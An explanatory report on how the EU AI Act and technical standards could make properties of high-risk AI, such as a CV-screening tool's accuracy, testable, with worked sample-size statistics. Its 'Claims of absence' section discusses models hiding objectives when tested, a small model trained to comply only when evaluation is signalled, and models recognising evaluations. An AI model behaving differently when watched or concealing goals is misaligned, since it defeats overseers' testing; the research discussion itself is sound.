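# How laws and standards specify checkable properties of high-risk AI systems

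## Laws, standards and the systems they cover

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk their use creates. It bans a short list of practices and leaves most systems alone. High-risk AI systems are permitted but carry the heaviest duties. Technical standards, written by committees of experts, set out how a product should perform or how an organisation should run itself. Both the Act and the standards cover properties such as accuracy, freedom from bias and human control. The practical question is whether an outside tester could establish that a particular system has these properties.

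The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a system that screens job applications. It compares CVs with a job description or with records of past hiring, then gives the recruiter a score for each applicant and a list of the top five. The Commission notes that the system could rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower, or exclude them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, report that Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm because it favoured men, a bias that came from training on historical data in which the large majority of applicants were men.

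The AI Act requires the screening system to be appropriately accurate. The system's maker may also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as evidence that the company has a procedure for dealing with risk. Suppose a tester runs the system on 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have judged, and it finds 170 of the 200 they considered suitable, or 85%. The Act contains no figure to compare this with, and the certificate concerns the company's procedures, so the tester can report the 85% but has no basis for calling it a pass or a fail.

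### The high-risk category

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. One is based on product safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it meets both of two conditions: it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product must pass a third-party assessment before sale. Annex I covers medical devices, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

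The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or to property. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct application. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

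The other route to high-risk status depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. The employment list begins with recruitment and selection, including software that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

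A provider can still argue an Annex III system out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm. For that the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
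- prepare the ground for an assessment.

The exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically in order to evaluate them.

For job applications, the European Commission treats software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories as preparatory, but classes software that produces suitability scores as high-risk because the scores affect who reaches the next stage. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring a recruiter to review the ranking. Splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules doesn't avoid it either, since the Commission would treat the combination as a single system.

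The provider itself judges whether a system is exempt, documents that judgement before sale and registers any system it considers exempt. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidance with practical examples. The Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May, and the consultation ran until 23 July.

### Providers and deployers

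The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional setting. In the recruitment case, the software company is the provider, the employer that buys the tool is the deployer, and the job applicant is neither.

The provider is responsible for most of what a tester would want to check. The European Commission points out that the system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market, whether or not anyone is using it yet. Employers use the system on their own applicants only afterwards. A tool that did well on applications for office jobs may do worse on a hospital's applications for nursing posts, and a test before sale will miss this unless it includes such posts.

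A deployer can also become a provider. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose and takes over the provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the company clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer may have a provider's obligations but lack the evidence needed to meet them.

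### Who supplies the detail

Under EU product law, including the AI Act, legislation sets the required results, standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate them, and conformity assessment verifies the demonstration (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). This assessment shows, before a system is sold, that it meets the legal requirements. The provider or an independent body carries it out, depending on the system.

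Lawyers use the term "essential requirement" for a legal requirement that states the result to be achieved but not the technical means of achieving it. An example is the duty to be appropriately accurate. Keeping engineering detail out of the statute makes it easier for one law to cover both surgical robots and CV software, but somebody else then has to provide that detail.

Harmonised standards are European standards that recognised bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Experts from national delegations write the drafts in a controlled vocabulary, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.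 An annex maps each standard's clauses to the provisions of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote on the draft. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

Citation gives a standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Anyone who follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but it must then defend its method in detail. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards every provider would have to devise its own proof, and assessors could hardly compare evidence across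 cases.

How much this helps the tester depends on what the standard contains. If a cited standard on accuracy named a measure, a test method and a limit for recruitment software, the tester could check the 85% against that limit. If it named only the measure and the method, the provider would choose the limit and could still claim the presumption. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that general AI standards can set meaningful limits for every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They would leave the limits to specialised standards for each field.

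### Standards for products and standards for organisations

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. A standard for bicycle helmets, for instance, includes a drop test and a limit on the shock that reaches the head. A management standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles and procedures. An auditor applying one to the helmet maker would ask who approves design changes and how the company handles complaints, but could finish the audit without testing any helmets.

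A firm can meet requirements for its procedures without meeting those for its AI systems, and vice versa. A company with excellent procedures can sell a screening system that misses good applicants, while a disorganised start-up can sell an accurate one. Good procedures make faults more likely to be found, so a management certificate has some value as evidence, though it is evidence about the company rather than the system.

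ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management standard, but the European Commission decided that it would not serve for the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers. Its goals and definitions do not match those of the required system, so the Commission asked for a new European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that this standard was published that month and lists the rest as still under development. The only finished standard therefore covers the provider's organisation, and those on the accuracy and robustness of the AI system itself are still to come.

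### Rules about means, results and planning

The same contrast appears in regulation generally. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule specifies the means, such as a particular device that a factory must install to control its pollution, and the inspector checks whether the device is there. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. The employer can then find the cheapest way to stay below the limit, and the inspector measures the exposure.

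A management-based rule specifies the planning process a company must follow. Food safety is a familiar example. Under the 1996 US rules, a meat plant must identify what could contaminate the food at each stage, find the points in production where it can control those hazards, set its own limit for each point, monitor those points, and record what it did when something went wrong. Government inspectors may read the plan and records and take samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its paperwork is good.

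Some management-based rules require much less. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law under which firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must draw up a plan to use less and have an authorised planner certify it. The firms need not carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it.

In their analysis, the choice among the three depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome and how similar the regulated firms are. Where measurement is cheap, a performance rule is workable and usually costs firms less than a prescribed technology. Where firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can reasonably prescribe the means. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firms then know far more than the regulator about their own risks.

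Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems differ too much, and change too quickly, for a fixed set of design rules or uniform performance tests. Blunt prohibitions can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to stop. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. They allow an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks. For example, a regulator can reasonably apply the same performance test to a car's AI-assisted braking system as to any other brakes.

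The exception is important for the AI Act because the Act classifies systems by intended purpose, so a test for software that ranks job applicants need not cover all of AI. Such software is still harder to test than brakes. Stopping distance can be measured physically, whereas an applicant's suitability is a matter of judgement, and an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job. A performance test for the screening system is therefore feasible, but people will dispute the criterion it uses.

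The Act mixes the approaches. Its duty to run a risk management process is management-based. Its accuracy duty resembles a performance rule but sets no limit, so it works much like the rule for the meat plant, where the firm picks the number. Meat inspectors can still rely on the shared view that contaminated meat is a failure, while recruitment software has no agreed equivalent.

### When the duties apply

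The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the screening system, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, the European Parliament and Council name late standards as one cause of the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed both deadlines.

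Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy of the screening system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A private employer could go on using an older, unchanged system indefinitely, but where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

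## What a property needs before anyone can check it

The tester in the recruitment example measured 85% and had no limit to compare it with. A limit alone would not have settled the matter. Had the Act required 90%, the software company could have answered that the tester used an outdated version, that the old applications came from a kind of job the tool does not cover, or that the recruiters who judged them were too generous. To rule out such answers, a statement about the system has to fix seven things before the test begins:

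1. the system and its version;
2. the conditions of use;
3. the feature or quantity in question;
4. the method of measurement;
5. the acceptance criterion, with the statistical confidence it calls for;
6. the evidence that the tester keeps;
7. the event that triggers a new check.

This list is a synthesis that no single standard or paper contains. Support for its parts comes from standards practice, experiments with hiring software and research on verification.

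ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), guidance for people who draft standards and regulations, supports the need to specify the system, the quantity and the method. It treats requirements for the object being assessed, test methods, and rules for running an assessment scheme as separate. Drafters should also make clear what the object is, since it may be a product, process, person or management system.

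A software product's name is not enough to identify the object being checked. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring tools that use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), compared each model's yes-or-no shortlisting decisions with its scores from 0 to 100. The cut-off score that best reproduced a model's own decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If the provider swapped the underlying model without changing what the recruiter sees on screen, an employer that shortlists everyone above 60 would therefore be applying a different standard.

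The same audit shows why the statement should include the conditions. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second, so a test that always put the stronger CV second would overstate how well they choose. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers state the conditions under which a performance figure is valid, along with its uncertainty.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that a claim becomes checkable only once someone has fixed its quantifier, interval, population and measure. "The system loses few good applicants" lacks all four. A checker would need to know how many count as few, over what period, among which applicants and by whose judgement of "good".

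The acceptance criterion has to be set before the result is known, because otherwise the provider can choose a limit that it already knows it meets. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a trial scheme in which an independent verifier sets minimum thresholds before the evaluation. The provider and verifier may agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones. Bisconti and Galisai apply the same reasoning to later changes, arguing that a rule written in advance should specify which changes require a new evaluation. Otherwise the provider would make that decision when a new test is least convenient.

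### Verifiable and auditable

A property is verifiable if a defined test, inspection or proof can show whether it is true. It is auditable if enough reliable evidence remains for an independent party to check the claim later. A system can have either quality without the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

Suppose a tester runs a well-defined test, reports a pass and then deletes the CVs and the outputs. The property was verifiable, but nobody can audit the result. Now suppose a provider logs every score, model version and recruiter's click for ten years but claims only that its system is "appropriately accurate". An auditor can reconstruct everything the system did but cannot determine from any record whether its accuracy was appropriate.

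In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability more broadly, as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment against predefined standards throughout its life. In their account, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both help. For example, an auditor can count the qualified applicants that an opaque system rejected without knowing why it rejected them. The audit does require documentation, traceable data, access to logs and predefined standards, which a vague legal phrase does not provide.

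The records must also be trustworthy. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not require that tampering with the logs be detectable. The proposal does not count records that can be altered as evidence. That is too strict for everyday use, since a provider can use an ordinary log to find faults in its system, and an applicant's own copy of a rejection letter may corroborate the log. But the objection is serious in a dispute where the provider would gain from changing the log.

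### "Appropriately accurate" as a full property

For the screening system, the legal phrase could become the following property: the system wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants. The 2% is an illustration and comes from no law or standard. With all seven elements in place, the property might read like this:

| Element | Entry for the screening system |
|---|---|
| System and version | Release 4.2, with a fixed underlying model, instructions and cut-off score |
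| Conditions of use | English-language applications for office jobs, in the file formats that the provider supports |
| Quantity | The share of qualified applicants who score below the cut-off |
| Method | A random sample of past applications that the provider did not use in development; two recruiters who cannot see the scores decide who is qualified, and a third settles disagreements |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 2%, at 95% confidence, with the sample size and the permitted number of errors fixed beforehand |
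| Evidence | The applications, the recruiters' judgements, all scores, the test script and the version record, in storage that reveals tampering |
| Trigger for a new check | A new underlying model, a different cut-off, or use for another kind of job |

The entry for the quantity defines "rejects" in terms of a cut-off. Without this definition, the provider could argue that only recruiters reject anyone, because the system produces only scores and a list of the top five.

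The system from the earlier test would fail because it missed 30 of the 200 suitable applicants, or 15%, while a system at the limit would miss about four. A system that gave everyone top marks would pass, so a usable specification must also limit how many unsuitable applicants the system lets through. Setting that limit is part of choosing the accuracy metrics.

### How many applicants the test needs

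If p is the true rate of wrongful rejection and the cases are independent, all n qualified applicants in a test get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system exactly at the 2% limit would wrongly reject none of ten qualified applicants 82% of the time, so a clean result on ten applicants is almost no evidence that a system meets the limit.

The test becomes informative when a clean result would be unlikely for a system at the limit. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%:

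(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.02 the right-hand side is 148.3, so the test needs 149 qualified applicants and no errors. For p = 0.001 it is 2,994.2, so a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by p, so a limit twenty times as strict takes about twenty times as many cases.

The 95% describes the procedure, which will pass a system whose true rate is 2% or worse at most one time in twenty. The chance that a system that passed is good also depends on how many bad systems are submitted for testing, so it may not be 95%.

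Only qualified applicants count towards n. In the earlier set of 1,000 applications, one in five applicants was qualified, so a tester would need about 745 applications to find 149 qualified people and about 15,000 to find 2,995. At five minutes per application, the larger test would take one recruiter 1,250 hours, and the method in the table requires two recruiters.

#### When errors occur

One error among 149 applicants does not support the claim at 95% confidence, even though the observed rate of 0.7% is below 2%. A system with a true error rate of 2% would make at most one error in 149 cases about 20% of the time. The result doesn't show that the system exceeds the limit either. The acceptance criterion must therefore specify who bears this uncertainty, and under the rule here the provider does.

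To allow one error, the tester adds the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a 2% limit this requires 236 qualified applicants. Allowing two errors requires 313.

The tester has to choose one of these plans before testing starts. Suppose the tester plans to check 149 applicants, finds one error, and then adds 87 more to reach 236. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no errors in the first 149, or with one error there and none in the next 87. The two probabilities add up to 7.5%, rather than the 5% stated on the certificate.

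Good systems often fail small tests. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, would fail the 149-applicant test 78% of the time. With 313 applicants and two permitted errors, it would still fail 61% of the time. A provider that is confident in its system therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

#### When each subgroup must pass

A test that finds no failures among 149 applicants supports a claim about applicants overall. If they fall into six equal groups, by sex and three age bands for example, each group contains about 25 people, and finding no failures among 25 people supports only the claim that the group's failure rate is below about 11%. The system could be rejecting one in ten qualified women over 50 and still meet the overall limit.

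If the 2% limit applies to each group, each of the six groups needs its own 149 qualified applicants, or 894 in total. If a group makes up only 5% of qualified applicants, and the tester doesn't seek out its members, a random sample needs about 2,980 qualified people to include 149 from that group. Testing each group separately also gives the provider more chances to fail. A system with a true rate of 0.1% in every group would pass a single test of 149 applicants 86% of the time, but would pass all six tests only 41% of the time.

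#### When test cases differ from real ones

The formula assumes that the test cases are an independent random sample of the people the system will judge. Suppose career changers make up 20% of real applicants but do not appear in the test. If the system wrongly rejects 10% of career changers and 0.5% of everyone else, its real rate is 2.4%, which is above the limit. Adding more cases from the same source would not reveal this, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the error from leaving out a group.

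Test cases are also not independent, though less obviously, when a tester expands a small collection by making several versions of each item. Fifteen versions each of ten CVs make 150 files, but they describe the careers of only ten people. If the system mishandles one of those careers, it may well mishandle all fifteen versions.

Artificial cases solve a different problem, which is that nobody knows for certain who was qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, both of which can be wrong or biased. They instead built pairs of CVs in which one candidate is better qualified by design. They used language models to write basic CVs that met exactly the required qualifications in 186 real job advertisements. They then removed some required qualifications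 to make a weaker version, or added some preferred ones to make a stronger one. A sound screener should choose the candidate who has all the other's qualifications and more.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose correctly in 96% of pairs. This does not mean it would wrongly reject 4% of qualified applicants, because choosing the better of two CVs is a different task from applying a cut-off to one. Castleman and colleagues call high scores necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. Few real candidates differ so neatly. For example, one may have the degree and another the experience, and the test does not define which to prefer.

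With real applications, the labels are uncertain again, and this matters more when the limit is strict. If 3% of the people the recruiters label "qualified" are not, a perfect system would reject them, appear to have a 3% error rate, and fail a 2% limit. The error rate of the reference judgements therefore has to be well below the limit, which is why, in the table, two recruiters judge each application and a third settles disagreements.

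### Repeatable results from variable systems

Two competent laboratories that test the same bicycle helmet should get nearly the same result. This is harder to achieve with AI because a model can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai explain that engineers can often remove the variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software libraries. But the fixed set-up no longer resembles real operation, in which the system runs across many machines under changing loads.

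They propose requiring the measured property to be stable rather than requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with fixed seeds and versions. It would then vary the conditions to reflect real use and report how much the measurement changes between runs and between hardware configurations. The provider would declare which components behave randomly and supply a packaged test environment so that others can repeat the tests. The standard would set how much variation is acceptable.

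Suppose a laboratory runs the screening system twice on the same 500 qualified applicants. The first run wrongly rejects three people and the second rejects four, including one person rejected both times. The rates are 0.6% and 0.8%, and either run would satisfy the 2% limit at 95% confidence. The result is repeatable by this standard, although five applicants received a different answer the second time.

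Those five people have grounds for complaint. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), a study of CV screening by pairs of AI agents, draws on earlier research showing that similar overall behaviour can hide different outcomes for individuals. A stable error rate supports a claim about the error rate. If the law or the employer also requires that the same person get the same answer, that is a second property and needs its own limit.

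Experiments on resume screening show that a tester who measures only a model's accuracy can miss a large instability in its decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) presented the same qualifications in different wording, structure and polish. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of their models at identifying stronger candidates, with a validity score of 0.781, yet it reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when only the presentation changed. Mistral-7B, with a validity score of 0.644, reversed 41.4%. Both are small models that anyone can download, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

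### Inspection, tests, proofs and records

Statistical tests suit rates, but many properties of a high-risk system are not rates. The method depends on whether the property concerns a feature that is present or absent, behaviour across many cases, behaviour in every possible case, or a past event.

| Method | Example from the screening system | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
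|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The recruiter can override any score | The function exists in this version | Whether recruiters use it, and use it well |
| Statistical test | At most 2% of qualified applicants score below the cut-off | A bound on the rate, at a stated confidence | Rare cases, and people unlike those in the sample |
| Formal proof | The software never deletes an application that no recruiter has opened | The rule holds for every sequence of events in the mathematical model of the program | Whether the model and the rule match reality |
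| Records | A recruiter reviewed every rejection in March | The event took place, if the records are complete and unaltered | What would happen under other circumstances |

Formal proof gives the strongest result but applies to the fewest cases. Kekatos and colleagues count a technique as formal only if it produces something an independent tool could check, such as a derivation or a counterexample. By this criterion, a picture of the words a model weighted most does not qualify, however persuasive it looks. They also stress that nobody can verify a system without first defining "correct". The rule about deletion meets this requirement because "delete" and "open" are definite operations in the software, but "never rejects a qualified applicant" does not, because no formula defines a qualified applicant. Formal methods can also prove limited robustness properties of some models.

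Checking a single legal duty may take several methods. To verify that a person can oversee the screening system, an inspector could confirm that the override exists, test how often recruiters catch a bad score, and use the records to see how often they overrode one last year. An override that nobody has ever used would pass the first check, but its lack of use should worry anyone who reads the records.

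### Claims of absence

Some claims are about what a system lacks. A provider might say that its screening system has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that influences its behaviour but does not show in tests. An example would be a tendency to favour former employees of one of the provider's investors.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, which look only at a system's outputs, cannot establish such claims. These tests include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu reason that a model that conceals an objective whenever it is under test leaves the same record as a model with no such objective, so neither analysing the record nor running more tests of the same kind can tell the two apart. They call a claim "fragile assurance" if it goes beyond what the structure of its evidence can support or if no independent party can reproduce it, though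 such a claim may still be true.

They apply the argument only to hidden objectives, deception, early signs of a loss of human control, and limits on catastrophic capabilities. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, specified kinds of robustness, and narrow limits on capability. Tests can also show that something is present, since one clear instance is enough.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under certain conditions, passing a test cannot establish that a system follows its intended rules everywhere, because systems that behave alike under the test can behave differently elsewhere. The proof assumes a finite number of tests, an evaluator who sees only behaviour, and a system that can detect some signal that it is being tested and is flexible enough to act on it. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a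 small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the input openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the signal was only implicit. The experiment does not show that such systems are common.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

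The argument about identical records is sound, but it depends on the system being able to distinguish a test from real use. A chatbot might plausibly recognise an elaborate fictional emergency as a test. A screening system, however, receives a CV and returns a score, and a tester can mix test CVs into an employer's ordinary flow of applications. If nothing distinguishes them from real ones, the system has no cue for concealment, and the sample-size calculation applies again. Rare triggers remain a problem. A clean result on 2,995 cases is compatible with a rate just under 0.1%, or almost 1,000 cases in a million, and an objective that becomes active only after a certain date might never appear in the sample.

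Seth and Sankarapu's claim that governance already demands proof of absence is less well supported. They classified 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the primary texts. By their account, one of the four, California's SB-53 on the most advanced AI models, explicitly requires a transparency report on catastrophic risk and the reporting of critical incidents. They treat the demand to show that hidden objectives are absent as an implicit technical assumption behind the report. But a developer could honestly describe its risk assessment, including the uncertainties, without claiming to have proved that anything is absent.

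Critics could also point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on incomplete evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate, while the most advanced general-purpose AI has no comparable limits. This reply is convincing for a general-purpose agent with many tools, but less so for a narrow system with one kind of input and one kind of output. Many of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk are narrow in this way.

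As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose using evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. Activation patching replaces part of that activity to see how the behaviour changes. A third technique compares the model before and after safety training. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

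Even at that accuracy, 10,000 honest responses would set off about 100 false alarms, so an auditor could not establish the absence of deception from the probe alone. The detection rate also holds only for deception similar to the scenarios in the experiment. A claim of absence based on internal evidence would therefore be another statistical claim, with its own sampling problem. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one fragile assurance with another. They respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, and they accept that governments should ask for narrower claims if independent verifiers cannot reproduce the results. They would revise their position if, within two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

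The provider of the screening system can narrow the claim now. A tester could draw 2,995 CVs at random, make a copy of each that differs only in naming the investor as a former employer, and compare the decisions. If none changes, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the investor's name alters fewer than 0.1% of decisions for CVs of that kind. The provider can also limit the harm a hidden objective could do, for example by giving the system no network access and having recruiters read a random share of the low-scoring applications. An inspector can check both arrangements. Seth and Sankarapu note that such controls bound the risk only while they remain in place, and that they do not show whether the objective exists.

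## What the laws require of a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out what a high-risk system must be like and what its provider must do before selling it. Some duties describe a required result in general terms, such as the "appropriate level of accuracy" in Article 15. Others require a process, such as risk management under Article 9, or a feature, such as automatic logging under Article 12. An inspector can check that a feature is present and read the records a process leaves, but needs a defined threshold to judge whether a result is adequate.

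### The duties, article by article

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to estimate the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after sale, and take measures against the risks it has identified. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no scale for that judgement. For example, Article 9 does not specify how much more often the screening system may reject qualified women than qualified men.

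The same article contains the Act's closest equivalent to an acceptance criterion. Before sale, the provider must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. The software company therefore cannot measure 85% and then adopt that as its target. Only the requirement that the threshold be "appropriate" might prevent it from setting a target of 70% in advance.

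Article 10 regulates both how providers handle data and the quality of the data. It covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they keep for an independent evaluation before sale. The provider must have suitable practices for collecting and labelling the data, finding biases and gaps, and stating what it assumes the data measure. Stating these assumptions matters for the screening system because past hiring decisions are an imperfect measure of suitability. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which the system will work.

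Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, though the Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Article 13 requires that the system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and that it come with instructions for use containing specified information. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output and stopping it.

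Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than statistics does, where it means the share of all predictions that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The wording on robustness is even looser, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

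The table compares the wording of each duty with the seven elements of a checkable property. "Act" means that the Act specifies the element, "In words" that the Act gives only a general term for it, "Provider" that the provider has to specify it, and "Open" that the duty does not address it.

| Duty | Kind | System and version | Conditions | Quantity or feature | Method | Criterion | Evidence | New check |
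|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risk (Art. 9(1)–(5)) | Process | Open | Provider | In words | Open | In words | Provider | Provider |
| Test before sale (Art. 9(6)–(8)) | Process | Open | Provider | Provider | Open | Provider | Open | Open |
| Govern data (Art. 10(2)) | Process | Open | Provider | In words | Open | In words | Open | Open |
| Use suitable data (Art. 10(3)–(4)) | Result | Open | Provider | In words | Open | In words | Open | Open |
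| Document the system (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Process | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Open | Act | Provider |
| Log events (Art. 12) | Feature | Open | Provider | Act | Open | Act | Act | Open |
| Be transparent to deployers (Art. 13(1)) | Result | Open | Provider | In words | Open | In words | Open | Open |
| Supply instructions (Art. 13(2)–(3)) | Feature | Open | Provider | Act | Open | Act | Act | Provider |
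| Allow effective oversight (Art. 14) | Result | Open | Provider | In words | Open | In words | Open | Open |
| Be accurate (Art. 15(1) and (3)) | Result | Open | Provider | Provider | Open | In words | Open | Open |
| Be robust and secure (Art. 15(4)–(5)) | Result | Open | In words | In words | Open | In words | Open | Open |

No duty specifies a measurement method or a numerical limit. The criterion is clearest for logs and instructions, where an inspector only has to check that they exist. Someone must still decide which events are relevant enough to log.

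An assessor can check accuracy by combining these duties, taking the threshold from the provider's testing under Article 9, the metric from the instructions, and the version, test procedure and reports from the technical documentation. But the provider wrote all of these, so the assessor is verifying that the screening system meets the company's own target of 70%. The Act sets no minimum figure that the assessor could use to reject that target as too low.

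The lack of a limit also makes it harder to tell when a system needs a new conformity assessment. One is required after a substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance. Suppose an update reduces the share of suitable applicants that the system finds from 85% to 80%. The company could argue that compliance is unaffected because 80% is still appropriate, and an authority would have no figure to cite in response.

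### What the provider must document

Annex IV requires the provider to make specific claims about some of the terms the law leaves open. The provider must describe its test procedures and test data, and include reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also list the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Finally, it must state the system's expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used.

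The breakdown matters because the screening system could find 85% of suitable applicants overall but a smaller share in one group. For example, the 170 it found could be 108 of 120 suitable men (90%) and 62 of 80 suitable women (78%).

Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metric, but does not expressly require it to justify the threshold at which either figure is good enough. The threshold may still appear in the required description of the provider's risk management. The Commission could probably close this gap without a new law, because Article 11 empowers it to amend Annex IV where, in light of technical progress, assessors need more information to judge compliance.

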